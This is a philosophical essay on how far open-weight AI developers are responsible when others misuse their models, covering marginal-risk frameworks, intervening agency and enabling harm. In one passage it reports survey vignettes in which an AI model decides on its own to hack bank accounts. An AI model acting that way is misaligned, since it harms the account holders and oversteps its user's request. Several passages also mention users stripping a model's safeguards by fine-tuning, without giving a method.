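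Another reason to keep a causal requirement is that it helps identify who is responsible when contributors have no common plan. Overfishing destroyed the cod stocks off Newfoundland, and one trawler fewer would not have saved them. The crews shared no intention, so we have to identify those responsible by asking whose boats took the fish. Companies that publish open-weight models are in a similar position, since they are competitors and not acting together.

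Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland offer a way of judging people who may have contributed to a harm before anyone knows who caused what. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) sets out their account and criticises it. In their main example, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty others each shovel a load of garden waste into the water, which rises until Robinson drowns. Suppose forty loads were enough to drown him. If the loads go in one after another, the first forty drown him and the other eleven contribute nothing. If they all go in at once, each load probably contributes.

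Barry and Øverland say that Tom has a reason to keep his waste out of the lake because he may be one of those who cause Robinson's death. If the order is random, his chance of being in the first forty is 40 in 51, or about 78%. The reason is stronger the higher that chance is and the worse the harm would be, and Tom must weigh it against the cost of refraining and any good his act would do. It doesn't matter that Robinson would have drowned even if Tom had kept his waste out.

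The critical article raises three difficulties. First, someone who knows that his load will be the forty-fifth has no reason of this kind to hold back, though many people would think it wrong for him to join in. Second, the reason may be too easily outweighed when the chance is small. Third, it isn't clear why being among the causes is so bad when one's share is tiny. For example, if Mary drives her SUV around the desert for fun, her emissions may make a drought worse by an amount that no one could notice.

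The problem of tiny shares hardly applies to AI developers. Mary's emissions are spread thinly over millions of people, whereas a particular model produced the pictures of a particular woman. Any widely used model also has a high chance of being among the causes. The problem of the forty-fifth load is more relevant, because it applies to a company that publishes a model so far behind its rivals that no offender would bother with it. Barry and Øverland's answer, that the company has little to worry about, seems correct in that case.

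### Marginal risk

People who argue about open models ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other tools, and rarely use the word complicity. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain.

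Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also applied it to two threats. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, since attackers already had automated tools for that, but considerable for sexual images made without consent. Offenders already had Photoshop, but open models could be fine-tuned on a chosen person and then used by people with no special skill.

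*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), sets a stricter test. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater with open models than with closed ones, and greater than with other technology or less capable AI. To justify restricting publication, the risk must also exceed that from weights already public.

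Both are difference-making tests, which subtract the harm expected without the release from the harm expected with it. This is the same comparison as in premise 4. It is the right calculation for a government considering a ban, because a ban can prevent only the additional harm. But a marginal risk of zero doesn't show that the developer bears no responsibility. NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, partly because it has no way to weigh the risks against the benefits.

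Whether a release makes a difference to the harm also depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with the tools people have now or with a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model through an API. A developer that compares its release only with what rivals have already published does not have to consider whether it could have offered its own model more safely.

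### Thirty victims or 130

Suppose a developer publishes an image model and 130 offenders use it to make sexual images, each of a different person. Had the developer kept the model private, 100 offenders would have made such images with older tools, again with one victim each. The marginal risk of publishing is therefore 30 victims. Is the developer answerable for those 30 or for all 130?

How many victims the release left worse off depends partly on facts that the totals leave out. Perhaps 100 of the offenders already had working tools and switched because the new model was quicker, while the other 30 were beginners who could not have managed without it. Then the release made the difference for 30 victims, and the rest would have suffered anyway. Or perhaps all 130 offenders would have tried with the older tools, each with the same 100 in 130 chance of success, about 77%. In that case the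 release took from each victim a 23% chance of escape, as Tally took from Ross the chance that the telegram gave him. The lost chances still add up to 30, but the release left all 130 victims worse off.

If the 30 were beginners, then on Gardner's reasoning the developer is still answerable for all 130 wrongs, because it contributed to each of them. It can cite the 100 it displaced in its defence only if it published the model in order to displace them. On Kaiserman's account, the developer is more responsible for the 30 than for the 100, and perhaps not responsible at all where an offender was certain to succeed anyway. Kaiserman's account is the better measure of blame, because it would be strange to blame a developer as much for a victim who would have been harmed anyway as for one who would otherwise have been safe.

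The larger number is still the right one for some purposes, because all 130 victims are in pictures made with this model. If one of them asks the developer for help in tracing a picture or getting it taken down, she shouldn't have to prove that the man who made it was a beginner. So the developer owes something to all 130 people, though it deserves most of its blame for the 30 it would have spared by withholding the model.

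Even the figure of 30 may understate the difference, because it counts offenders rather than harm. If each offender made 10 images with the older tools and makes 50 with the new model, the total rises from 1,000 to 6,500. The 100 offenders who would have succeeded anyway make 4,000 of the 5,500 extra images.

### When every developer reasons this way

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models, and releasing either model is enough to raise the number of victims from 100 to 130.

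| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 100 victims | 130 victims |
| A publishes | 130 victims | 130 victims |

Company A expects company B to publish, so it predicts 130 victims whether or not it publishes too, and concludes that its own release adds none. B reasons the same way about A. Both publish, and 30 more people become victims than if neither had published, but neither company attributes any of them to its own release. By publishing, each company also helps make the other's prediction come true.

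The excuse is weaker when A is unsure whether B will publish. If A is only 90% sure, its own release adds 0.1 × 30 = 3 expected victims. The philosopher Shelly Kagan reasons this way about people who buy chickens from a shop that reorders in batches of 25. A shopper probably makes no difference, but she should count her small chance of making a large one. Kagan's method gives A no reason to hold back when it is certain that B will publish. Barry and Øverland's does, because A would still have to count the chance that offenders will use its model, which is high when two equally good models are available.

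Successive releases raise a further problem, because each becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each release increases the number of victims by 3%. Starting from 100 victims, each release adds fewer than four, but after the tenth there are about 134. In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up even when each release looks acceptable.

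OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its study of the model, gave more weight than earlier OpenAI releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune those models for misuse, which would tend to overstate the difference that gpt-oss made. They treated the comparison as only one part of the release decision, alongside the available safeguards and other evidence. But once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the next developer could count it among the models already available.

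Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, ties a developer's duties even more directly to what rivals offer. An open model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. A developer's duties can therefore shrink when competitors' closed models improve, even though the developer's own model is as dangerous as before.

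The framework has two provisions that limit this. Developers must suspend the release of any model that crosses one of the framework's red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks. They should also periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the appropriate threshold for release. In the example of the ten releases, a developer doing this review would find the 34 extra victims only if it compared its model with the tools people had before the first release, rather than those they had just before its own.

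## Whether another person's free choice breaks the link

Suppose the stranger in case 1 could not have made his images without the released model. The developer can still reply that it only published the model, and that the stranger chose what to do with it. The stranger is an intervening agent, a person whose free choice comes between a contributor's act and the harm. Under one legal doctrine, such a choice breaks the link between the earlier person and the harm, and many people who have never heard of the doctrine share the intuition behind it.

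### The voluntary intervention principle

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the voluntary intervention principle in *Causation in the Law*. Under this principle, someone is normally not criminally responsible for a harm if a second person's "free, deliberate and informed" act then brings it about. The second person must not be acting in concert with the first, and must either intend the harm or recklessly run the risk of it. Wind and rain don't break the link, so a camper who leaves a fire smouldering is responsible for burning the forest if a breeze fans the flames, but not if a passer-by pours petrol on them.

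The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on the principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*. Kennedy had given a drug user a syringe of heroin, and the user injected himself and died. The judges held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical article on this line of cases, points out that it is odd to treat an addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice.

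Applied to AI, the principle protects developers more when users are malicious than when they are ignorant. The stranger in case 1 and the harassment firm in case 2 know exactly what they are doing, so their choices break the link between the developer and the harm. In case 3, neither the hobbyist nor the company that built the app knew that the hobbyist had weakened the model's medical advice. Unless the company was reckless, nobody in case 3 made the kind of choice that the principle requires, so it does not protect the developer. The principle is therefore a strange way to measure how well the developer behaved.

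Even the principle's defenders leave room for complicity. Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer who argued for it, wrote that the last free agent bears responsibility "along with his accomplices". On his view, a developer has not caused the harm but could still be held responsible for helping.

Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, took a similar view of causation. He wrote that people have "an ingrained view of the world" in which blame depends on how a harm comes about. They don't treat recklessness about what another person might do as comparable to recklessness about a natural event. Kadish found the source of this view "a bit mysterious".

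Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes Kadish's remark and considers whether the intuition arises because earlier acts are less likely to end in harm. The figures that illustrated Kaiserman's measure fit this explanation, since publishing the weights carried a 10% risk of harm and the stranger's decision carried a 90% risk. But the earlier act isn't always less risky. Suppose 10,000 people download a model and each has a one in 1,000 chance of abusing it. The chance that at least one of them abuses it is over 99.99%, which is higher than the chance that any particular abuser succeeds. Probability alone therefore can't explain the intuition, and for a popular open-weight model it counts against the developer.

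The courts have not followed the principle consistently either. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a group of cases in which a police officer fires at a suspect and kills the person the suspect is using as a human shield. The officer's choice is free enough to make him liable for negligence, but it doesn't relieve the suspect of responsibility for the death. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her sleeping former lover. He was left in constant pain, and after doctors told him he would not improve, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. His request was deliberate and informed, and so was the doctors' decision to grant it. The Court of Appeal still told the trial judge to let a jury decide whether she had murdered him.

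*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which one person can cause another's voluntary act. The more expectable a response is, the less it breaks the link, even if it is fully voluntary. Feinberg compares the earlier act to pulling a trigger. If a slight stimulus is enough to provoke someone, most of the explanation lies in that person's character, and the act is mainly theirs. If it takes an overwhelming stimulus, as in *Wallace*, the act belongs partly to the person who supplied it.

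For AI developers, these two ideas support opposite conclusions. Publishing an image model is a very slight stimulus, since nearly everyone who downloads it will never use it against people they know, and the stranger's conduct owes far more to him than to the model. But it is entirely expectable that somebody will abuse it. Feinberg's account seems right to make the break a matter of degree, but it has the same difficulty as Kaiserman's measure, because the answer depends on whether one asks about this man or about all the model's users.

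### Wronging the supplier

Bazargan-Forward argues that the presence of an earlier contributor makes the intervening agent's conduct worse, but doesn't ask whether the intervening agent makes the earlier contributor's conduct less bad.

In Bazargan-Forward's main example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. Both raised the chance of the damage, but when the vandal reaches the bulldozer, she can decide whether the worker's mistake will contribute to a theft, while he could never decide what she would do. If he were watching her on a security camera, he would be at her mercy. By taking the bulldozer, she uses his mistake for a purpose he rejects and makes him accountable for the damage, so its victims may demand compensation from him. Bazargan-Forward concludes that she wrongs the worker as well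 as the owners of the property. If the worker had instead forgotten the brake and the wind had pushed the bulldozer downhill, he would owe just as much, but nobody would have wronged him.

Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal wrongs the worker even if nobody ever asks the worker to pay. The worker has still lost something, because other people would now be entitled to impose costs on him if that would help the victims. He is no less wronged because he could have avoided this by taking the keys, just as someone who walks through a dangerous district is no less wronged by a mugging because she knew it might happen.

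On this view, the stranger in case 1 wrongs both the people in his images and the developer, provided the developer really rejects what he did. That is a reason to make him pay first, but it gives no reason to think the developer did less wrong. Bazargan-Forward explicitly leaves that question open, so a developer that cited the paper in its own defence would be misreading it.

The argument is also least convincing when the supplier is most careless. Bazargan-Forward imagines a man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing the guns from his car window in a high-crime district. A criminal picks one up and commits a murder with it. Bazargan-Forward maintains that the murderer has wronged the gun owner as well as the victim, though it would be hypocritical of the owner to complain. A simpler view is that someone so indifferent to how his guns are used is not wronged when a murderer uses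 one. A company that published a powerful model without testing it would be in much the same position.

### Full blame for another person's act

*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) challenges the voluntary intervention principle, at least as a moral principle, by comparing two killings. In one, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him. In the other, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the lover of Omar, a violent man who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth to get Mouzone killed, and Omar freely decides to take revenge. In both cases, Stringer's act had an 80% chance of ending in Mouzone's death.

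Blomberg thinks Stringer is as much to blame in the second version as in the first. Blomberg argues that people are responsible for what they directly control, such as a decision, the movement of a finger or the words they speak. They are also responsible for what follows from these acts if they intended and foresaw the result, and if it came about in roughly the way they expected. The same goes for blame. Stringer moves his finger in one version and his lips in the other, and each movement causes the death he intended. These conditions can be met whether he causes the death through a bullet or through another person. Omar is fully to blame as well, because one person's blame doesn't reduce the other's.

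Some philosophers object that nobody can cause a free act. Blomberg answers with a variation in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar holds the antidote. Omar is free to save Mouzone, but if he doesn't, Stringer's poison still causes the death. Others object that a person is a much less reliable instrument than a gun, since Omar might give up his plan if he saw a police car. But someone who killed with an elaborate machine that the slightest disturbance would have stopped would still be a murderer.

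Blomberg's argument is convincing for people who intend the harm, and it would apply to a developer that released a model so that others would use it to harass the developer's critics. But few developers intend harm, as Stringer does. Blomberg suggests that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing is also responsible for it, but not fully to blame. If so, the developer is less to blame because it didn't want the images made, not because the stranger acted freely. A company whose careless wiring started a fire would be less to blame for the same reason.

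The paper mostly sets recklessness aside, however, and recklessness is where Kadish thought people saw a difference. A difference may be justified, because people could hardly lend a car, teach chemistry or sell kitchen knives if they were as responsible for every misuse someone else freely chose as they are for faulty wiring. They need to be able to assume that other adults will mostly behave decently. That is a reason to give suppliers some latitude, but it weakens as evidence of a particular misuse builds up, as it already has in the developer's logs in case 2.

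### Doing, allowing and enabling

Philosophers have traditionally divided conduct that involves harm into doing harm, such as pushing someone into a river, and allowing it, such as failing to throw a rope to someone drowning. Most people think doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it. A developer whose model someone else misuses doesn't fit easily into either category.

Barry and Øverland add a third category, enabling harm, to doing and allowing harm. In their account, which Woollard (2019) sets out in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, two questions distinguish the three. Did something the person did, rather than failed to do, play a part in the harm? Does an unbroken causal process run from her action to the victim? If Sue pushes a cart down a hill and it hits Bill, the answer to both is yes, and she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she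 doesn't put a rock in its way, the answer to both is no, and she allows harm. If she takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart, she enables harm, because she has acted but no unbroken process runs from her through the cart to Bill.

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested whether other people draw these distinctions. They ran three experiments, each with 240 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read one short story about John, a cart and an injured man named Tom. In half the stories, John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have avoided it, and in the other half he had no way of knowing. In one experiment, participants had to choose between doing and allowing. In another, they could also choose enabling, and in the third, they rated from 1 to 7 whether John should compensate Tom.

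| What John does | Called it enabling, when John knew | Compensation, when John knew | Compensation, when he couldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 13% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Puts down a rock that stops Tom escaping | 53% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Removes a rock that would have stopped the cart | 37% | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Does not put a rock in the cart's way | 20% | 4.3 | 2.6 |

Participants expected John to pay about as much for knowingly enabling the harm as for pushing the cart, and about as little for innocently enabling it as for innocently standing by. They were more divided on what to call his action when he knowingly removed the rock. Enabling got 37% of the answers, one vote more than doing (33%), and allowing got 30%.

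The philosopher Samuel Rickless holds that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it, so removing the rock is no harder to justify than leaving the cart to roll. If he is right, and if publishing a model is enabling, then developers have a considerable defence, because their moral position towards the stranger's victims would be much like that of bystanders.

Barry and Øverland argue that someone can contribute to a harm that another person chooses to do. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, a reply to their critics, Barry (2019) gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorial regime, which uses them to terrorise its population. The country contributes to the harm by enabling it, and Barry calls knowingly giving others the means to do harm "a particularly problematic way" of contributing. Barry and Øverland distinguish enabling harm from allowing it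 by what they call giving rise to cost. The regime's victims can say "we would be safe if you had not been involved" to the country that sold the arms, but not to a country that merely failed to rescue them.

Rickless and Barry partly have different cases in mind. Rickless's definition of enabling covers withdrawing an obstacle to a harm already on its way. Sue doesn't have to add anything to a cart that is already rolling, but a regime without weapons is not yet shooting anyone. Rickless could answer that the regime's intentions were the threat and its lack of weapons was the obstacle. That stretches the idea of an obstacle, because by the same reasoning a shop that doesn't sell someone a gun is protecting everyone he wants to shoot. Supplying the means seems worse than standing by, and Barry's view fits such cases better.

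Barry's example also depends on the word "knowingly". The seller knows who the buyer is and what he is like, as the developer in case 2 does if it has read its logs. The developer in case 1 releases its model to everyone at once and knows only that some people will misuse it. Barry and Øverland hold that people must give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. By that standard, the developer in case 1 should give up something to prevent abuse, such as some of its model's ability to draw realistic bodies, but perhaps not the whole release.

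API access is harder to classify than a download. In case 2, the developer's own computers generate the threats, and the firm's software passes them on. The firm chose the victims and the purpose, but the process from the developer's computers to a victim's inbox is nearly unbroken, so saying that the developer enabled the harm may understate its part.

### Who removes the safeguard

Safeguards resemble the rock in the cart's path, since they stand between a user and a harm. Woollard argues that it matters who has a claim to a barrier, not just who needs it. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car is in its way. If Bob drives off in Victor's car and the boulder kills Victor, Woollard thinks Bob has done harm, not merely enabled it. If the car is Bob's own, he has only enabled harm, which Woollard counts as a form of allowing harm. If a snake has bitten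 Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once, Woollard says he may take his own car but not Victor's.

A developer that turns off a model's safety filter is more like a zoo that opens a tiger's cage than like Bob withdrawing his own car. Bob had nothing to do with the boulder, whereas the developer supplies both the model and the filter, just as the zoo owns both the tiger and the cage. The developer therefore can't excuse itself by saying that the filter was its own to withdraw, any more than the zoo could by saying that it owned the cage.

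In case 1 the stranger removes the safeguard himself. How we classify the removal makes little difference to his own blame, because he goes on to do the harm, but it makes some difference to the developer's. Hart and Honoré's principle would treat the stranger's conduct as all the more deliberate, because he made two free choices, first to undo the model's training and then to make the images. On Feinberg's account, the developer's position depends on how much the removal was to be expected. The person who removes a safeguard explains most of the harm if removing it takes real skill and money, but less if a beginner can do it in an afternoon, since a safeguard that weak shows little more than that the developer disapproved.

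Case 3 is closer to the philosophers' examples. The patient's heart trouble corresponds to the rolling cart, and the original model's tendency to send people to a doctor corresponds to the rock, which the hobbyist removes without knowing that anyone is below. Most participants in Barry and colleagues' third experiment would probably not have asked much of him. But the fine-tuned model also told the patient that he probably had indigestion, which kept him at home. That answer is like the rock that stops Tom from escaping, and the company put it in the patient's way.

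Woollard's point about claims could matter in case 3 too. Suppose the patient had used the app for a year while it ran on the original model, and the company then switched to the derivative without telling him. He could fairly say that the company had taken away a protection he was entitled to rely on. A patient who had never used the original model could not say this, though he could still complain that the app was unsafe. In both versions, the developer put the barrier there and someone else removed it. The developer's failing, if it had one, was to hand over a model whose protections could disappear without warning.

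### How people assign cause and blame

If Hart and Honoré's principle reflects ordinary thinking, we would expect people not to treat a developer as a cause once a malicious user is involved. Carro and Lagnado (2026) provide some evidence about this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, which reports five online studies of people in Britain and the United States. All participants read a story in which someone hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They then rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how far each party caused the losses, was to blame for them and could have foreseen them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

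In the first study, 50 people read that a user named Henry Brown had asked an AI to "generate money quickly", and that the AI had decided by itself to rob a bank. They rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. The second study split about 160 people into three groups. When Brown explicitly told the AI to break into accounts, his blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47, even though the AI carried out the theft. When the AI chose the method, or both the goal and the method, participants blamed it more than Brown.

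In the third study, which recruited 160 people, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to rob the bank and he did it. Participants gave him 87 for blame, the same as when he gave the order, and gave the AI 57. The fifth study, which also recruited 160 people, split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, participants gave the tool 79 for blame, the language model 70 and Brown 28.

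The fourth study added the developer and had 159 people in its final sample. In the story that 81 of them read, Brown ordered the theft, and the developer had released the AI to beat its competitors despite having discovered that it could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. The other 78 read that Brown had only asked for money and then gone out for groceries, leaving the AI unsupervised, and that the developer had not done enough security testing.

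| | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brown orders the theft** | | | |
| User | 86 | 88 | 71 |
| AI | 54 | 49 | 53 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| **The AI chooses the theft** | | | |
| User | 38 | 36 | 25 |
| AI | 73 | 68 | 61 |
| Developer | 82 | 82 | 62 |

The story in which Brown orders the theft is nearly a direct test of the voluntary intervention principle. His choice was free, deliberate and informed, and participants still gave the developer 78 for both cause and blame. They blamed Brown somewhat more, but the difference between his cause rating and the developer's was too small to be statistically reliable. Participants also thought the losses would have been fairly likely without Brown (59) but much less likely without the developer (29). Perhaps they assumed that if he hadn't given the order, somebody else would have.

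The developer's presence did not reduce the malicious Brown's blame either. His blame was 88 in this study and 87 in the second study, where the story had no developer. That fits Blomberg's view that two people can each be fully to blame for the same act. When Brown had only asked for money, adding the developer lowered his blame from 50 to 36. This comparison is imperfect because Brown also went out shopping in the new story, though that ought to have raised his blame.

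These results count against the idea that everyone shares the intuition Kadish described, but they are much weaker evidence of how people judge an ordinary developer. In both stories the developer had done something plainly wrong, either ignoring its own test results or skipping tests it should have run. Carro and Lagnado did not include a developer that had tested its model carefully and released it with good safeguards, or a user who fine-tuned a model or removed its protections. High ratings for the developer might therefore reflect its carelessness rather than any general view about suppliers.

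Ratings of cause also can't settle who deserves blame, because people's moral opinions affect how they describe causes. In Barry and colleagues' first experiment, 83% of participants said that John did harm by pushing the cart when he knew Tom was below, but only 57% said so when he couldn't have known, even though the push was the same. If participants in the AI studies called the developer a cause partly because they already disapproved of it, citing their answers as a reason to disapprove would be circular.

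Lay judgement is more useful for predicting how people will react to a real case, since lawyers often appeal to common sense about causes and juries have to apply it. Such predictions are still uncertain. In *Wallace* the attacker caused all of the victim's suffering, and the Court of Appeal seems to have expected the jurors to find that she had caused his death. They acquitted her of murder and convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

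## What a developer must know or intend

Carro and Lagnado's bank-robbery stories include two careless developers. Lawyers would usually call the one that ignored its test results reckless and the one that tested too little negligent. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) grades everyone who builds or uses an AI system on the American Model Penal Code's scale, which runs from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. For suppliers, the scale needs two more categories. Wilful blindness means avoiding the facts that would confirm a suspicion, and statistical knowledge means knowing that some customers will do wrong without knowing which ones.

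### Six ways to sell a gun

In Kaiserman's Gun Trader case, a trader knows that a man is looking for a gun to kill someone. She doesn't particularly want the victim to die, but she sells the man a gun, and he commits the murder. Kaiserman produces the other grades by changing what she knows or wants.

| State of mind | The gun sale | A developer in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| Shared purpose | She sells the gun because she wants the victim dead | It builds an undressing feature because abusers will pay for it |
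| Knowledge of a particular wrong | She knows the buyer means to kill, and doesn't care either way | It keeps serving a firm that it knows is harassing people |
| Wilful blindness | She strongly suspects, and stops the buyer before he can tell her | It cancels a test because it expects an alarming result |
| Recklessness | The buyer is raging about a neighbour, and she thinks he may well shoot him | It knows beginners can strip out its safeguards, and releases the model without trying to improve them |
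| Negligence | The buyer's questions would alarm any careful trader, but she isn't listening | It never considers how people might misuse its model |
| Statistical knowledge | She sells to thousands of strangers and knows that a few will kill | It knows that some users will commit fraud, but not who |

Kaiserman quotes an English judgment under which someone who deliberately sells a gun for a murder "may be indifferent whether the third man lives or dies" and still be an accomplice. Courts elsewhere have sometimes required that an accomplice act with the purpose of helping the crime. Morally, it is hard to see why indifference should excuse the seller, who only had to refuse one sale.

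The trader might appeal to the doctrine of double effect, to which *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013) devotes a chapter. Under this doctrine, people may sometimes bring about a harm they foresee, provided they don't intend it as an end or a means and the good they do is great enough to outweigh it. The trader doesn't intend the death, since she keeps her money even if the buyer changes his mind about killing. But her profit on one gun doesn't outweigh a life, so the sale is still wrong under the doctrine.

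The developer with the undressing feature has a harder time showing that it doesn't intend the harm. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". If the feature would sell only to people who abuse it, their abuse is the developer's means of making money.

Wilful blindness deserves about as much blame as knowledge, because a trader who stops her customer from telling her what he plans to do is keeping herself ignorant so that she has an excuse. A negligent trader suspects nothing but should have, and what she should have noticed depends on her expertise. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) therefore expects more care from AI developers than from everyday users. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further and would treat a developer as knowing about any risk reflected in its training data. That seems too strict,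 because a large language model's training data touches on almost every known danger, and its developer would count as knowing about all of them.

### One buyer in 10,000

Suppose a gun shop knows from long experience that one buyer in 10,000 will kill someone with the gun. If it sells 100,000 guns, it should expect ten killings, and the chance that there will be none is about one in 22,000. The shop can be more certain that someone will be killed than the trader was that her single customer would kill, since he might have lost the gun or changed his mind.

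Hilbert thinks that large totals matter even when percentages are tiny. He cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its active users in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to 630,000 people if 900 million use ChatGPT. He adds that the United States has prosecuted fewer than forty people for treason in over two centuries, yet nobody considers treason too rare to care about. Rarity does not excuse a traitor, but it may be relevant when judging a shop that sold maps to 10,000 people, one of whom turned out to be a traitor.

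The owner's certainty that some customer will kill is also a poor basis for blame, because it depends on the shop's size. If the owner splits the business into 100 independent shops selling 1,000 guns each, every shop has only about a 10% chance of arming a killer. Nobody running one of these shops knows that any of their customers will kill, but just as many people die. If certainty about the total made the original owner complicit, splitting the business would remove the complicity without saving any lives.

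A better explanation of the difference between the trader and the shop is what each would have to do to prevent a death. The trader would have to turn away one man, who had no claim to the gun, while the shop would have to turn away 10,000 people, 9,999 of them harmless. But suppose a background check flags 1% of buyers, including half of the killers. Among 10,000 buyers, the shop would refuse 100 and prevent half a killing on average, or one for every 200 refusals, assuming the killers it refuses don't find guns elsewhere. A shop that could run this check and doesn't has a much weaker excuse, though it still doesn't know that any particular customer is a killer.

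Certainty about a rate of killings is therefore not enough to make the shop complicit. But it obliges the shop to look for reasonable precautions, and if the shop ignores them, it is reckless and shares responsibility for the killings they would have prevented. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, can draw a similar distinction. McKenna (2011), in *Probabilistic Knowledge of Third-Party Trademark Infringement*, treats accomplice liability, in which the helper bears the same liability as the wrongdoer, as only one of two ways the law deals with people who contribute to others' wrongs. Accomplice liability suits the trader, who knowingly joined in one man's crime, better than the shop, whose fault lies in how it runs its business.

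AI developers seldom have a figure as good as the shop's. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) studies AI agents that break into computer systems, which companies use to test their own defences and criminals use to steal from them. Nobody can say how many people will use such an agent, how skilled they will be, or exactly what the agent will do. A developer may be certain that the rate of misuse is above zero without knowing whether it is one in 1,000 or one in a million. Those two rates could justify very different precautions, so the developer has a reason to find out more before release.

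### Knives and cars

If being certain that some proportion of users will cause harm were enough for complicity, every maker of kitchen knives would be complicit in stabbings, and every carmaker in drink-driving. A charge of complicity that applies to every knife maker can't distinguish good suppliers from bad ones, even if their contributions are justified. Kaiserman's condition that a contribution be culpable allows that a knife maker may contribute to a stabbing without doing anything wrong. It is difficult to explain why the knife maker isn't culpable without excusing everyone else.

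The answer depends partly on how the benefits compare with the harms. Knives do a lot of good, and few people could cook without them. Many developers likewise argue that AI's benefits far outweigh even large risks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* objects that it is dangerous to trust developers to predict the benefits accurately when their lawyers will say that the harms were impossible to predict. The answer also depends on how much harm one user can do. At the gun shop's rate, each sale leads to an expected 0.0001 deaths. If only one user in ten million used a model to kill 10,000 people, there would be an expected 0.001 deaths per user, ten times as many, even though misuse would be a thousand times rarer.

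Suppliers also differ in what they can do about misuse. A knife maker can do little beyond rounding off the point, because a knife that cuts meat will also cut people. A carmaker can fit an immobiliser to stop thieves. An AI developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or limit who gets it, so comparing its model to a knife is a weaker defence. Hilbert suggests that a clear warning about a rare danger might shift responsibility from the designer to the user. That could work for careless users, such as the company in case 3, but not for deliberate misuse, because a murderer already knows that guns kill and the victim never sees the warning. Following a recognised safety standard is a better defence, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects developers to use it against charges of recklessness, though its strength depends on how much the standard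 demands.

The product's main use seems to matter too. A teaching note in Open Casebook's *People v. Lauria* points out that the people who run Facebook know that some customers use its marketplace to trade drugs and guns. Ross Ulbricht knew the same about his online marketplace, Silk Road, but drugs and guns were most of its business, and a jury convicted him of conspiracy. This test is too generous for a general-purpose AI model. Almost all use of such a model is harmless, so the developer would escape blame however terrible the rare misuse was. The test works better when applied to one feature at a time. People may use an image model mainly for illustration, but use its ability to undress a photographed person mainly for abuse.

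### What scientists owe

Scientists have argued about similar questions in dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends. The problem came to policymakers' attention in 2001, when Australian scientists studying mousepox engineered a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. They did not want to help anyone make a weapon, but a reader of their work might have tried something similar with smallpox.

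According to Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), the idea of dual use shifts attention from what scientists intend to how they manage risk. Nobody can oversee everything others do with knowledge, so responsibility has to be shared, but sharing it doesn't reduce it. In *Taking due care* (2008), Kuhlau, Eriksson and colleagues think life scientists should consider the harmful implications of their work, protect access to sensitive materials and knowledge, and report activities of concern. But they limit the duty of prevention to harm that is foreseeable and highly probable, and they don't hold scientists responsible for preventing bioterrorism as such.

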